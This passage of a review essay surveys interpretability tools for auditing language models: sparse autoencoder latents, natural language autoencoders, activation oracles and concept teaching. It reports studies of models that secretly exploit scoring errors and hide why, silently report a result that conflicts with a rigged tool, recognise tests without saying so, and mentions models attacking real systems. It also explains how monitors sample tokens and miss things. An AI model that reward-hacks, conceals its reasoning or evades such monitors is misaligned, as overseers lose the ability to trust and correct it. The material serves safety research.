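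An auditor's choice depends on how long the sign of a problem lasts. A hostile tone or a false persona may run through a whole reply, so averaging should preserve it. A single wrong digit in a dosage or one unsafe line in a long program could disappear in the average, just as the strength of the word direction fell from 5 to 0.01. An auditor could use averaged latents to choose which replies to read closely, but would miss replies whose only problem was that brief.

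Averaging also simplifies graphs of how latents affect one another. Der and colleagues examined a 14-turn conversation in which a model first refused a user's requests, then complied, and finally produced repetitive nonsense. The graph of averaged latents still had about 1,300 nodes after automatic pruning, and the researchers cut it down further by hand. They traced the nonsense back to a latent for jailbreak attempts and then to earlier ones for nuclear weapons and AI safety disclaimers. When they tried the same with ordinary latents, they found no latent for jailbreaks, and the path led to chemical names and a data format. They selected this single conversation, so it illustrates the method but doesn't show how often it works.

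A dictionary can hold both kinds of latent. The team trained a nested SAE in which half the latents reconstruct the average and the full set reconstructs each token. It reconstructed single tokens almost as well as an ordinary SAE and explained more of the model's computation in the graphs. But its latents described a reply less completely than those of either specialised SAE, perhaps because each level had only half the latents.

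### Labels at the wrong level

Auditors seldom see a latent's exact boundary. They see a label, which can be broader or narrower than the latent, and the two errors have different consequences. In the earlier test set, 100 sentences were about birds, and 20 of those were about robins. If a latent is active only on robins but is labeled "birds", an auditor who trusts the label will conclude that the 80 sentences about other birds contain no birds. If the latent is active on all birds but is labeled "robins", the auditor will wrongly conclude that those 80 sentences are about robins. The "living room" latent's label was too broad because it left out the restriction to English. Labels based only on a latent's strongest examples tend to be too narrow.

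*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that helps people find where labels go wrong. It shows an expert 20 passages that activate a latent, some weakly and some strongly, along with labels from three language models. The expert decides whether the labels fit and, if not, whether they missed a pattern in the spelling, they missed a pattern in the context, or there was no pattern to find. A program learns from these decisions to make the same kind of decision about the remaining latents.

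Three experts used the tool on all 16,384 latents of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. They classified 45 to 51% of the latents as having good labels, 43 to 46% as having no coherent pattern, and only 5 to 9% as having a pattern that the label missed. If they are right, most of the failures come from the dictionary, and better labelling would fix few of them.

The totals are rough, because each expert gave a final category to only about 100 latents and the program classified the rest. Compared with a more careful set of 233 judgements, the experts' own decisions had an average F1 across the categories of 0.60 to 0.65, while the program's had only 0.23 to 0.29. The category for latents with no coherent pattern is also ambiguous, because an expert may be unable to tell a latent that detects nothing in particular from one that detects something people have no concept for. An auditor would want to treat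 these very differently.

Still, the experts caught failures that automatic scores missed. They recognised 67 to 87% of the latents that had no coherent pattern, while a method based only on scores recognised 10% and classified most of the rest as well explained. One expert looked at a latent for words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another for the word "state". The first was apparently active on every such word except "state", much as in the absorption of "short". Each label looked accurate on its own, and the expert found the gap only by comparing the two latents.

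The experts averaged 40 to 55 seconds per decision in these checks. At 45 seconds each, making one decision about every latent in this fairly small dictionary would take about 205 hours. Smith and colleagues suggest giving more weight to latents that are often active, since an auditor sees them most. For example, suppose a dictionary has 990 clear latents, each active on 0.1% of tokens, and 10 unclear ones, each active on 40%. The unclear latents make up only 1% of the dictionary but produce about 80% of the activations an auditor reads.

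Another approach lets the auditor choose the level of the label. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) does this for neurons in image models. The auditor supplies lists of concepts at different levels, such as whole objects, parts and colours, and a second model marks where each concept appears in a set of images. A search then finds the combination of up to three concepts, joined by "and", "or" or "and not", that best matches the areas where the neuron is active. Fit is measured as the area of overlap divided by the total area the two cover.

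The result depends on the list, as the made-up latent for winged things shows. It was active on 160 sentences: 80 about birds, 40 about aeroplanes, and 40 about bats and butterflies. It missed 20 sentences about penguins and other birds, which count as winged things here.

| Concepts on the user's list | Best label | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| robin, animal | animal | 0.27 |
| bird, aeroplane | bird or aeroplane | 0.67 |
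| bird, aeroplane, winged thing | winged thing | 0.89 |

An auditor can ask for a label at any level, and a low score indicates that the latent doesn't fit it. But the auditor has to think of the right concept first, so the method is less useful for discovering something unexpected. La Rosa and Gilpin developed it for neurons and for images, where a concept has a location, but a concept such as deception can't be outlined in a text.

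Their study asked participants directly whether an explanation's level of granularity matched the images that activated the neuron. Those ratings measure whether a label suits a neuron, not whether it helps someone find a fault in a model. The experts who used DECODE also judged labels, and language models did the judging for turn-averaged SAEs. None of these studies measured whether people audit better with broad latents or narrow ones.

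Researchers could test this by adapting the auditing game. They could plant faults in several copies of a model, give each auditor the same amount of time, and count the faults found and the false alarms. The comparison would be cleaner if every auditor used the same dictionary, with some seeing its latents individually and others seeing them in groups. Using dictionaries of different sizes would confound the result, because a larger dictionary also covers rarer concepts and has more absorption.

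## Can the gap be closed by translation or by teaching people new concepts?

An auditor who reads latents depends on the units the dictionary contains and on labels that may not fit them. Some researchers have instead trained language models to describe activations in ordinary prose. Others have tried teaching people concepts that only a machine had learned.

### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average error

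$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}(z)\|_2^2$$

Here *h* is the activation, *z* is the description and *ĥ(z)* is the rebuilt activation. An SAE has the same kind of error term, but it rebuilds the activation from latents instead of text. The reconstructor learns by gradient descent, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if they lead to a small error.

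This loss doesn't require readable text, and some early runs produced garbled text while the reconstruction improved. The team therefore starts by training both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and adds a penalty to keep the descriptions readable. The reconstructions account for 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations after training on the summaries, and 60 to 80% after full training. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65%, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the models are different.

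A verbal description of an activation can mention an animal, a bird or a robin, whichever suits the activation, while a dictionary's levels are fixed once training ends. Absorption also matters less, because a reader who sees "robin" knows that a bird is involved, although a keyword search for "bird" would miss it. Sentences have structure that a list of active latents lacks, and they can express the attitudes that Chalmers considers essential.

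People still influence the level of detail through the prompt for the summaries. The prompt specified the four or five features most important for predicting the next words, each described in about 5 to 15 words. The summaries kept their style of short paragraphs with topic headings throughout training. A prompt for one broad theme or twenty details might have produced descriptions at a different level.

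### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian, and the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the prompt's only obvious cue, the word "vodka". The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the team to suspect the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with responses in the original language.

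In another case, the model had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool. A graph of latents supported this, because latents for numbers ending in 91 were active on the original problem. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers doubt that the model had planned to deceive.

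In the audit, the researchers also looked for signs that the model recognised tests without saying so. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, one description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", though the model's written reasoning expressed no such suspicion. To measure how often this happens, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each transcript and had a language model grade the descriptions. They counted a transcript as aware if at least one of its 50 descriptions was graded as showing awareness. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, reports rates of 16% for a test of destructive coding, 26% for a popular set of programming problems, and under 1% for real conversations with users. As expected, the rates fell when the researchers made test prompts more realistic and rose when they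 strengthened the model's internal representation of being tested.

A transcript counts as aware if even one description is flagged, so the measure is sensitive to rare errors. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware. The measure flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Chalmers's distinction applies to both, because the model was discussing tests, not taking one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the rates to compare conditions, not to estimate how often the model believes it is in a test.

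### Finding the general motive

For a harder test, the team returned to the auditing game in which a model secretly exploits errors in the system that scores its answers. The model had learned about these errors from invented documents describing an Oxford study of 52 biases. Further training had taught it to act on 47 of them, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide the reason. The auditor, an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, won if it discovered that the model knew its odd habits exploited errors in the scoring.

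Without access to the model's training data, agents with an NLA won 12 to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents that had only other interpretability tools. The SAE had latents for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea of bias in the scoring system. The NLA's descriptions named that idea but didn't significantly increase the number of habits the agents found, so in this game the agents mainly lacked a broad category to connect the habits.

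Some of the advantage may come from how the team built the NLA. The verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the invented study, while the SAE learned only from generic text. An auditor with access to the weights can legitimately use that knowledge, but the game therefore doesn't compare text with latents on equal terms. The choice of layer also mattered, since an NLA for a later layer mentioned particular biases but not their common source. Even with an NLA, more than five in six audits failed.

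### The right theme and the wrong details

NLA descriptions often contain false claims. One description of a prompt about a rabbit quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which the prompt didn't contain. The researchers had a language model check claims about the input against the original text, and found that claims about themes were true more often than claims about names or quotations. For a passage on Korea's Joseon dynasty, the description had the right subject but named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred on neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Anthropic therefore advises reading descriptions for their themes and confirming them by other methods.

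Part of this difference comes from generality, since a claim that fits a tenth of all texts will be true by luck more often than one that fits a single text in a million. The test also covers only claims about the input, which anyone can check. An auditor usually wants to know about the model's reasoning, for which there is no original text to compare against. A theme such as dishonesty may be enough to select a transcript for review, but not to establish whether the model invented a source or hid a failed test.

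A simple case suggests why training doesn't remove these errors. Suppose the verbalizer writes "sparrow" whenever an activation represents any small bird. The reconstructor minimizes its error by mapping "sparrow" to the average activation for small birds. The error is then the same as if the verbalizer had written "small bird", so the loss is no lower for the true description. In practice, true claims do help somewhat. Deleting them harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false claims, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims.

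*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests a similar argument, that reconstruction rewards descriptions for distinguishing activations rather than for being true. In 40 conversations, a monitor model compared the true account of an activation with rival accounts. When the rivals described other activations, the true account won all 320 comparisons. When the rivals were fluent accounts of the same activation with one, two or four false claims, it won only 56 to 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also criticizes the reconstruction criterion itself.

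Changing the training objective may help. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the reconstructor models the whole range of activations that fit a description, instead of predicting a single one as an ordinary NLA does. For example, "either pleased or angry" and "in some mood or other" could have the same average activation and the same average error, although they describe different possibilities. On three families of open models, the method kept the gains in useful information and slowed the growth of false claims. False claims had not grown during training in Anthropic's NLAs, so the problem may depend on the model or the training procedure.

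Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also reduced false claims, and improved results by letting the verbalizer use several layers and tokens. They tested whether the autoencoders reveal hidden knowledge, show that a hint misled the model, or catch something the model made up without saying so. Scores on every test rose early in training, but longer training lowered some of them, so better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a better audit.

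### Could fluent text hide a mismatch?

A few sentences about coffins were enough to expose the bad label on the coffee latent, because a latent is a fixed calculation that anyone can run on new text. The words in a verbalizer's description don't have fixed boundaries. If a model had its own slightly different concept of harm, like the "schmarmful" intent that a critic of SAE tests imagined, the verbalizer would probably describe it as "harmful", since English has no closer word, and an auditor would see nothing unusual.

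Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the information depends little on exact wording. But this test would not reveal the mismatch over harm, because a reconstructor that maps "harmful" to the model's own concept would probably map the French word to the same concept.

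Editing a description gives better evidence about what its words mean. When the model was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", the researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse. They rebuilt activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. The word "rabbit" in the description therefore had roughly its normal meaning, but an edit like this can't reveal a small difference in a concept's boundary.

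An auditor could find such differences by treating a word as if it were a latent. They would collect the activations whose descriptions mention harm, then measure precision and recall against human labels. This would be much slower than testing a latent, because every activation needs its own description of about 500 tokens. Describing a 500-token reply in full would produce 250,000 tokens of prose. Latents can also be used to check the descriptions with less computation. They mostly agreed with the descriptions, though the descriptions were often more specific than the latents could confirm.

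### Asking about an activation

An auditor can choose the level of detail by questioning an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer any question about another model's activations (Karvonen et al., *Activation Oracles*, 2025). For example, the auditor can ask whether a passage concerns an animal, and then which species. The oracle's training tasks include answering questions about a model's instructions, doing yes-or-no classification, and predicting the text around an activation.

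The auditor still has to think of the right question, and the question can suggest an answer. If an oracle answers yes when asked whether the model took a user for a Russian speaker, that answer may only be a plausible guess. An unprompted mention of Russian in an NLA's output is stronger evidence. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simply rewording a question changed scores by about 10%. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. The training used a single narrow set of questions, which probably made such errors more common.

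A correct answer may also reveal less about the model than it seems to. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle could reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and use it to answer. If the text contained a lie, the oracle might recognise it even if the original model had not. A negative answer is also inconclusive, because an activation can contain a concept that the oracle can't put into words. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies oracles that have such blind spots for particular concepts after fine-tuning. For an auditor, these blind spots resemble low recall in a latent and are just as hard to notice.

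### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

If a model has concepts that English can't express well, people might have to learn them from examples. AlphaZero, a system from Google DeepMind, learned superhuman chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its activations for concepts that people lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

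They represent a concept as a direction *v* in activation space. AlphaZero chooses a move by comparing possible continuations of the game. The researchers looked for a sparse direction on which the chosen continuation scores at least as high as a worse one at every step:

$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v\cdot z_t^{+} \ge v\cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for all } t$$

Here *zₜ⁺* and *zₜ⁻* are the activations *t* moves into the better and the worse continuation.

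Fewer than 2% of these directions were suitable for teaching. The researchers trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on example positions for a concept, then checked whether it chose the same moves as the full version in new examples. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because directions from AlphaZero's games didn't consistently describe them better than directions from human games did.

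Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each. They first tried the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. They never saw a name or description of a concept. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
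| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 25% correct to 47%. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But with 8 rises and 2 falls, the standard error must be at least 0.3, so the gain is less than three standard errors from zero. The study also had no comparison group that practised on other difficult puzzles, so the grandmasters may only have learned to expect counterintuitive moves. The researchers acknowledge this possibility and call the study a proof of concept.

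In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, and only then retreated it to that square. The advanced pawn weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen several moves later and come out ahead. Strong players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing pieces, but AlphaZero combined them in a surprising place. Its concept therefore overlaps with familiar ones and is neither broader nor narrower than they are. This grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles on the concept to solving two of four. But the researchers find it hard to say what the concept's examples have in common, and there were too few puzzles to tell whether the player learned AlphaZero's concept or a similar one.

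Another chess study, *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025), suggests that human concepts become harder to find in the deeper layers of a network. In a transformer that plays at grandmaster level, the early layers represented concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers. The deeper layers may only keep what is needed to choose a move, so the drop doesn't prove that new concepts had replaced the human ones.

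### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining words for concepts that models have and people lack. They expect useful words to have a middle level of generality. A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table would hardly ever apply, while *thing* applies to so much that it conveys little. Rosch's group explained the basic level of categories by a similar compromise between prediction and economy.

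Hewitt and colleagues argue for new words over long descriptions in existing words, because a long description is hard to reuse. Someone who had to describe a house every time couldn't easily form "houseboat" or "courthouse". Hewitt and colleagues also think a new word guards against wishful interpretation. If researchers find a neuron that responds to positive and negative reviews, calling it "sentiment" suggests that it matches the human concept, whereas a new name would remind them to check. NLAs have since made it more plausible that existing words are enough if the description is long enough.

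Teaching auditors a new name for a latent could also mislead them. Coley and colleagues suggested that people expect things with the same simple name to share hidden properties. If so, an auditor who learns a short name for a latent may generalise from it too confidently, even if the latent is only a fragment of a concept.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested whether a model can learn new words. They added a word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, and trained only the numbers that represent it. For one word, every training example asked for "a [new word] answer" and gave a one-sentence reply. Other words stood for concepts such as flattery, refusal and wrong answers. On average across seven such concepts, using the new word moved the model 92% of the way from its usual behaviour to that of the training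 examples.

The researchers then asked the model what each word meant. They combined its answers into a longer description, replaced the word with this description, and measured the effect on new questions. The descriptions were 83% effective on average, while the first synonym the model gave was only 25% effective. The descriptions varied widely in effectiveness. For a word that made the model use "like" more often, the word was fully effective but its description was only 32% effective, so a model can learn a concept that its description doesn't fully convey.

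Some of the synonyms worked on models but made no sense to people, and Hewitt and colleagues call these *machine-only synonyms*. For example, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that requested a single sentence. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and it also shortened replies from Gemini, a different and much larger model. An NLA's text could also mislead people in this way, because its verbalizer and reconstructor are copies of one model and could share meanings that human readers don't. Having a language model paraphrase the text might not expose the problem, since the meaning of "lack" carried over from one model to another.

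None of these experiments required a person to learn a new concept. They mostly taught human concepts to a model. The main exception was a word for answers to which Gemini assigns higher probability, a property with no simple human description. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when given the word, compared with 28% when given only five examples in its prompt.

### Learning categories as experts do

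An auditor would probably need long practice to learn new machine concepts, and these would add to the auditor's existing categories instead of replacing them, as the finer categories of Tanaka and Taylor's bird and dog experts did. Having a word for a concept would not be enough to understand it, and Hewitt and colleagues accept that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it.

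Chess is an unusually favourable case for teaching people new concepts, because the grandmasters had a lifetime of relevant knowledge and could learn from AlphaZero's solutions. An auditor studying a new kind of misconduct may have no reliable answers to learn from. Many latents also change from one training run to the next, so an auditor could spend months learning categories that are missing from the next dictionary.

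Teaching people new concepts makes more sense for a few concepts that recur in many models. "Evaluation awareness" is arguably one already. The phrase is recent, and auditors have had to learn its boundaries from cases. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built their grader, the main difficulty was separating descriptions that referred to a test from those that only described a test-like task. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, and the grader's results matched theirs 97% of the time.

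### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on breaking networks into understandable components and working out how they interact. In December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now gives more weight to research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

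Overseers may soon learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Anthropic also has incidents to investigate, including attacks by its models on real computer systems. Investigators want to know what the model was representing when it acted, which its written reasoning may not reveal.

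Lindsey reports that translating activations into text is proving tractable and that Anthropic now runs production monitors built on such tools. But the team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Because they make errors, they are better suited to a supporting role, in which a recurring theme in the descriptions flags a transcript and an investigator establishes the details by other means. Cost also limits their use, since describing every token becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. Monitors that sample tokens to save money can miss what they are meant to detect. In the blackmail test, descriptions of 50 random tokens revealed evaluation awareness less often than the model's own written reasoning did.
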